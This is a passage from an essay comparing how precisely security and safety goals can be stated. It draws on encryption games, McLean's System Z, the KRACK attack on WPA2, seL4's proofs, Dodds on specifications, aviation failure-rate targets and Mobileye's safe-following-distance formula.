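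4. The challenger flips a fair coin, encrypts m₀ if it lands heads and m₁ if it lands tails, and gives the attacker the result.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, including those of m₀ and m₁.
6. The attacker guesses which of the two messages the challenger encrypted in step 4.

Pure guessing gives her a one-in-two chance, so what matters is how much better she can do than that:

advantage = |Pr(the attacker guesses correctly) − ½|

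Her advantage is 0 if she has learned nothing useful and ½ if she is always right. The scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage. An attacker is realistic if her number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the key's length, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. The limit on computing power is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. With a 128-bit key, a machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

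No deterministic scheme is secure in this game, because it always encrypts the same message in the same way. In step 2, the attacker asks for the encryption of "attack". In step 3, she submits "attack" and "defend". If what she gets in step 4 matches what she got in step 2, the message was "attack", and otherwise it was "defend". She is right every time, because two different messages can't have the same encryption under one key, or the recipient could not tell them apart. Her advantage is ½ however sophisticated the cipher is. Outside the game, an enemy who intercepts identical encrypted orders on Monday and Tuesday likewise knows that the orders haven't changed.

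Secure schemes therefore use randomness. In one standard design, the sender picks a fresh random number r for each message and feeds r and the key into a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The sender combines the output with the message and sends the result along with r. The attacker now gets a different encryption each time, so she learns nothing from the comparison unless r repeats. If r has 128 bits and she asks for about a trillion encryptions, the chance that any of them reuses the r from step 4 is less than one in 10²⁶.

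That calculation assumes that the function's outputs look random to every realistic attacker. Nobody has proved that any function has this property. Cryptographers trust the ones in use because many people have tried to break them and failed. A proof can therefore show only that the scheme is secure if the function has the property. The goal is exact, but inspecting the scheme doesn't settle whether it meets the goal, which counts against the third premise of the argument for security's greater precision.

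The game also explicitly allows encryption to reveal a message's length. The two messages must be the same length because most encryption doesn't hide length, and the attacker could otherwise usually win by submitting a short message and a long one.

### Formal safety properties

A formal safety property requires that something bad never happens in any single run of a program. The bad thing need not involve injury. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) credit the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with the first definitions. According to Bowen Alpern and Schneider, an observer must be able to detect the bad thing after a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

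Formally, a run is an infinite sequence of states, and a requirement is the set of runs it allows. A requirement is a formal safety property if every run that breaks it begins with a finite sequence of states that no allowed run begins with. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A run that reads from a file and then writes to the network has broken the rule, whatever happens next.

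A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as every request getting a response. No finite stretch of a run can violate it, because the response might still come. Alpern and Schneider proved that every requirement on single runs combines a formal safety property and a liveness property.

The term "safety property" can be misleading. Clarkson and Schneider show that access control is a safety property in the formal sense, where the bad thing that must never happen is an operation by someone without the right to perform it. The requirement that a lift never move with its doors open meets the same definition. A paper that reports a proof of a program's "safety properties" could therefore be about security, physical safety or both.

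Noninterference is not a formal safety property, because a single run cannot show a violation. Suppose the clerk adds one to his counter, the cook adds one to his, and the cook sees 2. The program could be leaking the clerk's action by printing the sum of the counters, or the programmer could have started every counter at 1, in which case the cook would have seen 2 anyway. To tell which, we have to compare this run with another in which the clerk did nothing.

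Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for requirements like this. An ordinary requirement is a set of allowed runs, and a program meets it if each of its runs is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed *sets* of runs, and a program meets it if the set of all its possible runs is one of them. Some hyperproperties don't concern secrets. For example, requiring the average response time across all runs to stay below one second is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

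The survey *Assurance of System Safety* described proving either a security requirement or a safety requirement as proving a formal safety property. That is right for access control but not for noninterference, so some security goals have a different logical form from the usual safety goals. These security goals are just as precise, because a program either satisfies noninterference or doesn't, but they are harder to work with in at least two ways.

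The standard languages for writing requirements about runs can refer to only one run at a time. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) proposed logics that can refer to several runs at once, and built a prototype tool that checks some of the requirements written in them.

Second, engineers often develop a program by starting with a design that leaves many choices open and then narrowing it down. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that this method works well for formal safety properties but tends not to preserve security properties, which it calls "far more subtle". In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and the design doesn't settle which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies a requirement that the possible outputs be independent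 of the secret. An engineer then narrows the design by having the program always print the secret bit. Every run of the new program was a possible run of the old one, but the new program reveals the secret. This cannot happen with a formal safety property, because removing runs from a program cannot add a bad one.

For many programs, an engineer can recover the simpler kind of check by making a second copy of the program with its own variables and running both copies with the same public input but possibly different secrets. The two copies must never finish with different public outputs, which is a formal safety property of the doubled program. For example, if a program prints "high" when a secret salary is above 50,000 and "low" otherwise, copies given salaries of 40,000 and 60,000 print different outputs, so the program leaks information about the salary. Clarkson and Schneider generalise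 the method to any requirement whose violation always shows up in some fixed number of runs, using that many copies.

### Ruling out attacks nobody has listed

All these goals describe what an attacker must not achieve. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who works on formal verification, argues that a good specification of what a program should do can rule out a large class of attacks without mentioning attackers.

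His main example is code injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run the attacker's own instructions. One classic method is to send a program more data than it has reserved memory for, so that the excess overwrites the program's instructions. Another is to type database commands into a web form. Attackers keep finding new methods as engineers block the known ones, so any list of forbidden attacks is likely to be incomplete.

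Chlipala's argument avoids the list:

1. Take any specification that allows some behaviours and forbids others, and pick a forbidden behaviour that a program could carry out. Call it BAD.
2. If an attacker could inject any code he liked, he could inject a program that does BAD.
3. The system would then be capable of violating its specification.
4. A correct proof that the system meets its specification in every possible run shows that the system can't violate it.
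5. Therefore, if there is such a proof, no attacker can inject whatever code he likes.

Suppose an online service adds positive numbers, and somebody proves that it always returns the correct sum. The proof implies that no attacker can run his own code on the service, because such an attacker could make it return zero. Chlipala points out that proving only that the service returns positive numbers would also be enough to rule out this attack.

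The argument is sound, but it rules out only attacks that give the attacker complete freedom, and an attacker may not need that much. A service that returned the previous customer's number instead of the correct sum would leak private data while still meeting the requirement to return only positive numbers. Requiring the correct sum would prevent this leak, but, as Chlipala acknowledges, people can also forget to specify that a program must not leak secrets through the time it takes to answer.

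The proof also has to cover the program as it actually runs. A proof about an idealised machine in which data can never spill into instructions would miss the flaw the attacker uses. Goguen and Meseguer similarly wrote in 1982 that verifying a design is not enough, and that someone must also check that the code implements it, including details such as how the machine handles memory.

"Return the correct sum" is a precise statement of the program's job, and it would protect against a programmer's mistake as well as an attack. It is not a security goal, since it mentions no asset and no attacker, and it isn't a safety goal either. So some of the exactness that people associate with security may come from the programs having simple jobs. Chlipala expects very capable AI systems to have such wide freedom to act that nobody can specify their jobs concisely, although he thinks that even a partial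 specification could help keep attackers from taking them over.

### Interface, assets and attacker

The three security goals are precise because each specifies what people can do to the system and observe about it, what needs protection, and what the attacker is capable of.

| Goal | Interface | Asset | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Requests to open files, and the system's answers | Files with classifications | Any program that can gain access only by asking |
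| Noninterference | Commands, and the output that each user sees | What the clerk does | Anyone who sees only his own output, with unlimited time to study it |
| Encryption game | Messages and their encryptions | Which of two messages the challenger encrypted | Anyone with realistic computing power and no key |

Much of a security goal's precision comes from its interface. In Goguen and Meseguer's model, the function that gives each user's output completely describes what that user can learn from the machine. A verifier can therefore make a claim about everything a user sees, which would be hopeless if it included what users hear from each other outside the machine. Definitions vary more in how they limit the attacker. Noninterference limits what the attacker can see but not how well he can reason. In the encryption game, the attacker sees the whole encrypted message, and only her computing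 power is limited.

None of the definitions depends on what the attacker wants. They treat an attacker only as a set of abilities, so the system violates noninterference if the cook learns the payroll, whether by accident or on purpose. Distinguishing security from safety by intent therefore does not fit these definitions well. The distinction by direction fits better, at least for secrecy, since all three goals protect something inside the system from people outside it or in another part of it.

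The definitions don't mention harm either. Bell and LaPadula's conditions compare the general's clearance with the label on the war plan, and the proof doesn't depend on what would happen if the plan leaked. Before the proof begins, an official has to decide that the plan is top secret and the menu is not, presumably by thinking about who might get hurt. That decision is as much a matter of judgement as anything in safety engineering, but the proof takes the resulting label as given.

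## When a precise security goal is the wrong one

Bell and LaPadula's proof takes the labels on people and files as given. A computer can therefore satisfy their definition by changing the labels instead of protecting the files. In June 1986 John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, described such a computer on an online forum and called it System Z. He analysed it in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987).

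### System Z

System Z has only one kind of move. Whenever anyone asks for any kind of access to any file, the computer does three things:

1. It lowers every person and every file to the lowest security level.
2. It enters a permission for the request in its table of who may use which file.
3. It opens the file.

Suppose the general has the top secret war plan open, and the cook, who has no clearance, asks to read it.

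| | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| **General's clearance** | Top secret | Unclassified |
| **Cook's clearance** | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| **War plan's classification** | Top secret | Unclassified |
| **Who has the war plan open** | The general | The general and the cook |

Both states are secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition. The cook may read the war plan because his clearance is now as high as its classification. Lowering only the general's clearance would have made his access forbidden, but the war plan drops to the same level at the same moment. The later rule against writing to lower-level files also holds, because all files are now at the same level. Each move leads from one secure state to another, so by induction System Z always meets the definition, even though it lets anyone read any file.

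Proving the Basic Security Theorem doesn't show that a definition of security is the right one. In his earlier note on the theorem, McLean reversed the rule against writing down, so that people could copy secrets into unclassified files (his example was the *Washington Post*), and proved the theorem for the reversed rule. The proof works for almost any definition of a secure state, because the induction doesn't depend on what "secure" means. McLean thought the real problems, which the theorem doesn't help solve, were whether the definition captures what people mean by security and whether an actual machine meets it.

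As McLean pointed out, the US Department of Defense's 1983 criteria for evaluating trusted computers all but required a model of this type for formally verifying a design. The criteria also stated that the rule against writing down was enough to prevent leaks through Trojan horses, which are programs that secretly work for an attacker, but System Z obeys that rule and still leaks everything. *The Foundations of Computer Security*, an essay that discusses System Z, calls the field's answers to what makes a system secure surprisingly and alarmingly inadequate.

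### The defence of the model

Some defenders of the model replied that it was never meant to let labels change freely, citing the tranquility principle, which forbids changing the security level of a file in use. McLean answered that the principle does not appear in Bell and LaPadula's 1976 report and that one of the report's example rules violates it. He added that a model with no exceptions to tranquility would be too restrictive to be practical. For example, an army must eventually be able to declassify an old war plan.

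David Elliott Bell replied in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security* (1988) that the tranquility principle appeared in the first report, from 1973. He distinguished a strong version, in which files' labels never change, from a weak one, in which they change only when someone authorized to change them requests it. Anyone who dislikes System Z can add either version to the definition.

Bell's main point was that he and LaPadula had defined "security" to cover three aspects of the ordinary idea and had not claimed to cover the rest. He compared this to three definitions of the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. For 4 and 6, the usual definition gives 2, another allows both 2 and −2, and a third allows 0 as well. Bell denied that these differences show any of the definitions to be unsound.

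Bell also thought that a designer might want a system to relabel everything as unclassified, as System Z does. Forward observers, soldiers who work close to the enemy, might carry a computer that destroys its secrets when capture is imminent. It overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files as unclassified. The model represents only the relabelling, not the overwriting. Bell said that many accredited systems had similar functions.

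Bell is right that leaving something out doesn't make a definition false, but his example also counts against relying on the definition. The soldiers' computer protects its secrets and System Z gives them away, yet the model represents both by the same move. The designer can only tell them apart by looking at what the files contain, which the model doesn't represent. Bell treated checking whether the model matches the real machine as a separate task from the analysis, and wrote that correct analysis of a flawed description has no value.

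McLean tried to repair the definition by restricting moves as well as states. Under his version, a move may grant access or change a label, but not both, and it may not change a label if that would make someone's existing access forbidden. This rules out System Z, but a system can still lower the war plan's label while nobody has it open, then let the cook open it in the next move. McLean acknowledged that his version permits breaches of this sort and that he had only intuition to judge it by. He suggested that there may be several concepts of security, loosely alike as family members are, and that engineers should define the one they need for each application.

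### A proved handshake

System Z was hypothetical, but a similar gap between a proof and what people wanted from it turned up in WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks relied on. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router in what is called the four-way handshake. The messages confirm that both devices have the same secret, usually derived from the Wi-Fi password, and establish a new encryption key.

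Researchers had analysed the handshake in 2005 and judged it secure. Vanhoef's (2017) conference slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, listed the reasons for confidence: over ten years without an attack other than password guessing, and proofs that the negotiated key stays secret and that the encryption is secure. The paper of the same name, by Vanhoef and Piessens, nevertheless showed how to break the protection without guessing the password.

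The attack exploits how the handshake handles a lost message. The phone encrypts its data with the key and a counter. Like the random number r in the encryption game, the counter should never repeat a value under one key. When the phone receives the third message of the handshake, it installs the key, sets the counter to zero and replies. If the reply doesn't arrive, the router sends the third message again. The phone then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter to zero, so it reuses earlier counter values. An attacker within range can cause this by blocking the reply, although noise could also destroy it.

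As a toy example, suppose the key and a counter value of zero together produce the digit 7, and the phone encrypts a digit by adding 7 and dropping any tens. It sends 4 as 1. After the reset, it adds 7 again and sends 5 as 2. Because the phone reused the 7, an eavesdropper who knows that the first digit was 4 can work out the 7 and then read the 5 without learning the key.

The proofs were correct, but they did not cover the behaviour that the attack uses, as the verification company Galois explained in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, written the week the attack became public. The proof about the handshake concerned the secrecy of the key and the identities of the two sides, not when or how often the phone installs the key. A proof about this kind of encryption assumes that the counter never repeats. The handshake and the encryption each met their own goal, but nobody had stated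 a goal for the two together.

Correcting the goal took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures in 2017, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks. Earlier models of this type usually assumed perfect encryption, which nobody can break without the key. The 2020 model lets the attacker exploit repeated counter values and includes features that seem unrelated to security, such as a phone's battery-saving sleep mode.

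Without countermeasures, the known attacks worked in the model. With some of the later countermeasures in place, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake still confirms who is taking part. The proof rules out many attacks besides the known ones. But it came three years after the first attack and fifteen years after the first proofs, partly because the standard runs to more than three thousand pages and its parts interact in ways that are hard to predict.

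### What seL4's proofs assume

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the system small and proving properties of the code that actually runs. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that its C code, less than 10,000 lines long, does only what a formal specification allows. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from changing each other's data without permission, and that it enforces a form of noninterference.

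These proofs assume that the processor behaves as the model describes, and that the startup code and the small parts of the kernel written in assembly language are correct. They also require devices that can write directly to memory to be switched off or trusted. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct. A later project removed that assumption for some processors by checking the compiler's translation.

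The noninterference proof doesn't cover timing. Suppose the clerk's program and the cook's program share a processor with a cache, which is a small, fast memory for recently used data. If the clerk's program fills the cache, it pushes out the cook's data, and the cook's next read takes longer. The clerk can therefore signal the payroll to the cook by making the cook's reads slow or quick, much as he did by filling the shared disk. The proof's model specifies which values are in memory after each step, but not how long the step takes, so in the model slow and quick reads of the same value look identical to the cook.

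Engineers could add timing to the model, but to do it accurately they would need to know how long each operation takes in every cache state. Processor makers rarely publish that much detail.

### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, raised a more general doubt about security claims in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016). He argued that an attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because somebody may later find a new attack.

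No observation can show that a company is secure, so nobody can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary. Suppose a company makes its staff change their passwords every month. A critic who thinks the rule is useless would have to show that some company is secure without it. If the company drops the rule and nothing happens for five years, supporters can say it was lucky. New attacks can give companies reasons to add precautions, but no observation can show that an existing one is safe to drop.

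Herley's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks security is easy to check. Galois agrees with him that it is "impossible to test for security", since security concerns everything a system could do, and gives this as a reason to get security right when defining the system. The obvious reply to Herley is that a proof can cover cases no one has observed. Someone who proves that the cook sees only his own counter has covered every sequence of commands, including those no attacker has thought of.

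The reply is right about security relative to a stated model, but it also means that a successful attack may not disprove the theorem. The attack on Wi-Fi refuted the claim that WPA2 is secure, which is what Wi-Fi users cared about, but it did not refute either proof. Similarly, someone who reads the payroll by timing the cache hasn't found a mistake in the proofs about seL4. The more assumptions a proof has, the harder it is to refute and the less people can learn from it about the computers they use.

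Galois still thinks that such proofs make systems more secure, because later inspectors know which areas they can skip. The company compares this to smoothing air bubbles out of an adhesive sheet, where a team that works methodically from one corner, instead of poking at random, can tell the next team which part is finished. This works only if researchers describe their results accurately. The company warns them against writing "we have proved this protocol secure", since readers who think a proof is even slightly broader than it is will skip areas it doesn't cover.

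### Systems without a specification

WPA2 and seL4 had specifications, but Mike Dodds, a scientist at Galois, thinks that most software has none that it could be verified against. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), he imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it produces a verified version of the GCC compiler within a year. That would be extremely expensive, but mathematicians would know how to start because they have already verified a compiler. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, nobody could say what the proof should show.

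Dodds lists traits that useful formal specifications tend to share. Their mathematics is fairly simple, and people can reason with them. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users agree on them, and they don't change much when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that work out the structure of a file or message) have specifications that fit this description well, and they are where formal verification has succeeded. Dodds considers these systems a tiny and unrepresentative group.

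His example of a harder case is the PDF. It has a well-maintained public standard, which Galois spent several years trying to formalise for a US defence research project. But people who can't open a document usually blame the program, so every PDF reader repairs faulty documents, each in a slightly different way. Two readers may therefore interpret the same document differently. In a large collection, some documents clearly follow the standard and some are clearly built to exploit a weakness, but most fit neither description. They fall into U, the set of cases that a specification leaves unsettled. The formal specification Galois ended up with didn't match what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

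Dodds reports that there is no clear definition of an insecure PDF, so the security goal "open every harmless document and reject every malicious one" is as vague as many safety goals.

Asking a system's owners what they want doesn't always help. When Dodds asks clients for a specification, some give him two slides and others give him 7,000 pages of prose. If he finds the system breaking a rule in the document, they may say that it doesn't matter, or that they changed the rule six months ago. If he asks whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, they often don't know, because they have never had to decide.

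#### Replies to Dodds

Security may not need a complete specification. Dodds himself mentions the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language will not make memory errors. This guarantee is precise and doesn't depend on what the program is for. Chlipala's argument about code injection is similar, since proving one modest requirement can rule out a whole class of attacks. An engineer could therefore prove that a PDF reader never lets a document run its own code, even if nobody can fully define what a PDF is. This seems to me the best reply, though such proofs protect only the assets that someone has thought to specify.

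Another reply is that specifications are scarce because nobody has had much reason to write them. In a talk abstract, *What works and doesn't selling formal methods in industry* (2025), Dodds explains that verification costs too much for most projects to be worth it to a rational client, and that AI will probably change this. If proofs become cheap, more specifications will be worth writing. Dodds also concedes that compilers and microkernels look easy to specify today only because of half a century of work on the tools. Browsers may look easier in another fifty years. But he guesses that with cheap proofs, engineers would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because an AI system can't tell people what to want.

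Some researchers are working on that problem directly by helping people find out what they want. Examples include Lahiri's work on turning requests into specifications and the *claimcheck* tool. Dodds would like tools with the advantages of test cases, which cover only one situation each but are useful as soon as someone writes them. He is hopeful because programming is also a difficult way to say what one wants, and better tools have made it accessible to hundreds of millions of people.

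The blog Haskell for all objects to the idea that people can write specifications for AI coding agents instead of code, and gives an example of a specification that is partly code. If a specification has to be that detailed, its author has to make most of the same decisions as a programmer and can make the same mistakes.

### Components and whole systems

The first premise of the argument that security goals are more precise was that they refer to named assets and permitted actions. This is true of a cipher or a microkernel, because its designers chose a boundary and can list what crosses it. It is less true of the systems people build from such parts. A company can say that its Wi-Fi should protect "our traffic", but a list of the permitted actions would have to cover what a phone does when a message is lost or when the phone wakes from sleep. To write such a list for a PDF reader, the engineers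 would first have to agree on which documents are dangerous.

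## How engineers put numbers on safety

A large aircraft is far more complicated than a PDF reader, but its engineers have a numerical safety goal. Each kind of failure that would bring the aircraft down must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Few companies could give a similar limit for how often their payroll data may be stolen. If a precise goal is one with a number attached, safety engineering seems well ahead of security, which counts against the claim that security goals are more precise.

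### Risk that people accept

A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, such as a boiler that can build up too much pressure. Its *risk* depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers can seldom eliminate a risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. English law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". That phrase contains no number, and a boiler's owner has to weigh the cost of a second safety valve against the injuries it might prevent.

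The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2012 that the word "safety" is used sometimes for the absence of risk and sometimes for a level of risk that people accept. An airline that calls flying safe means that the risk is acceptable, but a nervous passenger may think it means there is no risk. A numerical target makes only the airline's meaning exact, because it sets how often crashes may happen rather than ruling them out.

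In an earlier essay, *Safe Design* (2006), Hansson pointed out that a designer also has to specify what it means to be safe against something. The first design principle he lists, inherently safe design, does not require a number. Engineers who follow it minimise the dangers in a process as far as possible, for example by replacing a flammable solvent with water.

### Safety integrity levels

The best-known general scheme of numerical targets is in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from hazards. Ladkin (2008) reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether a safety-critical system has reduced risk as far as the law requires. The standard has four safety integrity levels, each with a band of permitted failure rates. The software company itemis gives the bands as follows:

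| Level | Functions that people rarely need: chance of failing when needed | Functions in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank becomes dangerous about once every ten years, and an emergency shutdown system is the only protection. If the owner and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 2 × 10⁻³, which falls in level 2.

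The bands cover only random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks because it has rusted. According to itemis, nobody can sensibly give a probability for mistakes in the specification or the software, so the standard adds requirements at each level for how engineers develop the system. Engineers meet these by showing that they followed the recommended procedures.

### One in a billion

Aviation's target started from accident records. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains it, about a tenth of accidents had to do with aircraft systems, which came to four accidents in every ten million hours. The authorities wanted an improvement and set an objective of less than one in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, shares the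 risk equally among them:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

The guidance uses this figure as the approximate meaning of "extremely improbable". Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, explains that a "remote" failure has a probability of about 10⁻⁵ or less per flight hour, and an "extremely remote" one 10⁻⁷ or less. With these definitions, engineers who disagree about whether an engine fire is remote still mean the same thing by the word.

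The 100 is an assumed round number. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each just within its limit, could have a fatal failure every million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if one critical system fails at the target rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years is about 0.1. They consider this target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, but note that the aviation requirement excluded software faults.

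### Three billion hours of testing

To find out whether a system meets the target, the obvious method is to run it and count the failures. Suppose it fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

Pr(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

If λ is exactly 10⁻⁹, a test of a thousand hours will almost certainly show no failures, but so will the same test of a system that is a thousand times worse. The test has to be long enough that a system which misses the target would probably have failed. For 95% confidence, a system at the limit should have only a 5% chance of getting through:

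e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.05, so t = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 342,000 years, assuming nothing goes wrong in that time. Even testing 1,000 aircraft at once, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would take about 900 years.

At NASA, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

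Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a system, who watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. In their analysis, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run without failure for some time should give it even odds of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of a further billion is about one in a million. The observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds on another billion.

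Engineers can test more modest numerical safety goals. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 copies of the system could complete in about four months. But testing alone can't confirm the most demanding goals, which are also the best known, even though they are stated precisely.

### Other kinds of evidence

One way engineers have tried to get around the testing problem is to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as programmers fix it. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in a thousand after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation-style target after 23 repairs. But the last bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

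Another method is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, the chance of this is

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

If programs failed independently, three fairly good ones would make one extremely good system. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than independence would produce. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program fails on an input, the next team's is likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli add that a test can easily miss shared failures. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could run the system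 for a century and probably never see it happen.

A good record with similar products adds little evidence that a new one will be reliable enough. If a company's method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer who starts out with no opinion. After ten successes in a row, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target, so the record is weak support for a claim that failures are as rare as one in a billion.

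Proofs avoid long tests, but they apply to a description of the system and its surroundings. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, and that no such problems existed yet. The later proofs about seL4 are perhaps closest to what they had in mind, but they don't supply a failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers allowed much longer simulated tests, but engineers then had to worry about whether the test equipment was trustworthy. Meanwhile, the protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion times it was needed, a target a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years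 earlier. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following the practices for a given level shows about a system's reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for level 4 software, although another recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

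Littlewood and Strigini argue that certifiers should keep using numbers, and they seem to have a better argument than the engineers who would drop them and rely on good practice. Without probabilities, it is hard even to say which practices are good, because people want to know how often systems built that way fail. Littlewood and Strigini would rather have an official admit to limited confidence in a flight control system than certify it on evidence that can't support the claim. Society could also accept a less strict target at first, which would mean openly deciding how much risk to take.

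### A safe following distance

A safety goal can be a set of rules instead of a probability. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The paper starts from the same testing problem. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times better, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or thirty billion miles at 30 miles an hour. The company would have to repeat the whole test if a programmer then changed one line of the planning software.

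"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" sets the goal that a self-driving car should never cause an accident. It doesn't require that the car never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and could avoid that risk only by staying parked. The paper takes its goal from the legal duty to exercise reasonable care, and turns that duty into five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit someone from behind.

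To make this rule exact, take two cars on a single lane, neither of which ever reverses. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car needs some time to respond, and may even be accelerating while it does. After that it brakes, perhaps only as hard as the rules require. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

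Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_r is the least braking the rules require of the rear car, and b_f is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

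Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, which is 72 kilometres an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

Anyone who knows the two speeds and the gap can now tell whether the rear car is following at a safe distance. If it isn't, the rules require it to accelerate no faster than a during the response time, then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that has already stopped must stay where it is.

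Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than b_f. The argument resembles Bell and LaPadula's. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response either restores a safe gap or stops the car before a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the model, with separate theorems for cars driving in the same direction and cars approaching each other head-on.

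This safety goal has a yes-or-no test and a proof, which people tend to associate with security. It is precise because it replaces "don't hurt anyone" with a distance, much as Bell and LaPadula replaced "don't let secrets out" with a comparison of labels. Engineers can sometimes find a measurable substitute for harm in the open world, so safety goals don't always have to refer to it, contrary to the second premise of the argument for security's greater precision.

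### Who chooses the parameters

The formula is exact, but the gap it requires depends a great deal on the numbers that go into it.

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 metres |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 metres |
| The response time is 1 second | 56.5 metres |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 metres |

The proof doesn't establish which row is right. Suppose the rules assume that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and a car follows it at 41 metres. If the car in front has better brakes and stops at 10 m/s², the rear car can obey every rule and still hit it. Assuming harder braking makes such accidents rarer but requires longer gaps, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that assuming instant stops would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

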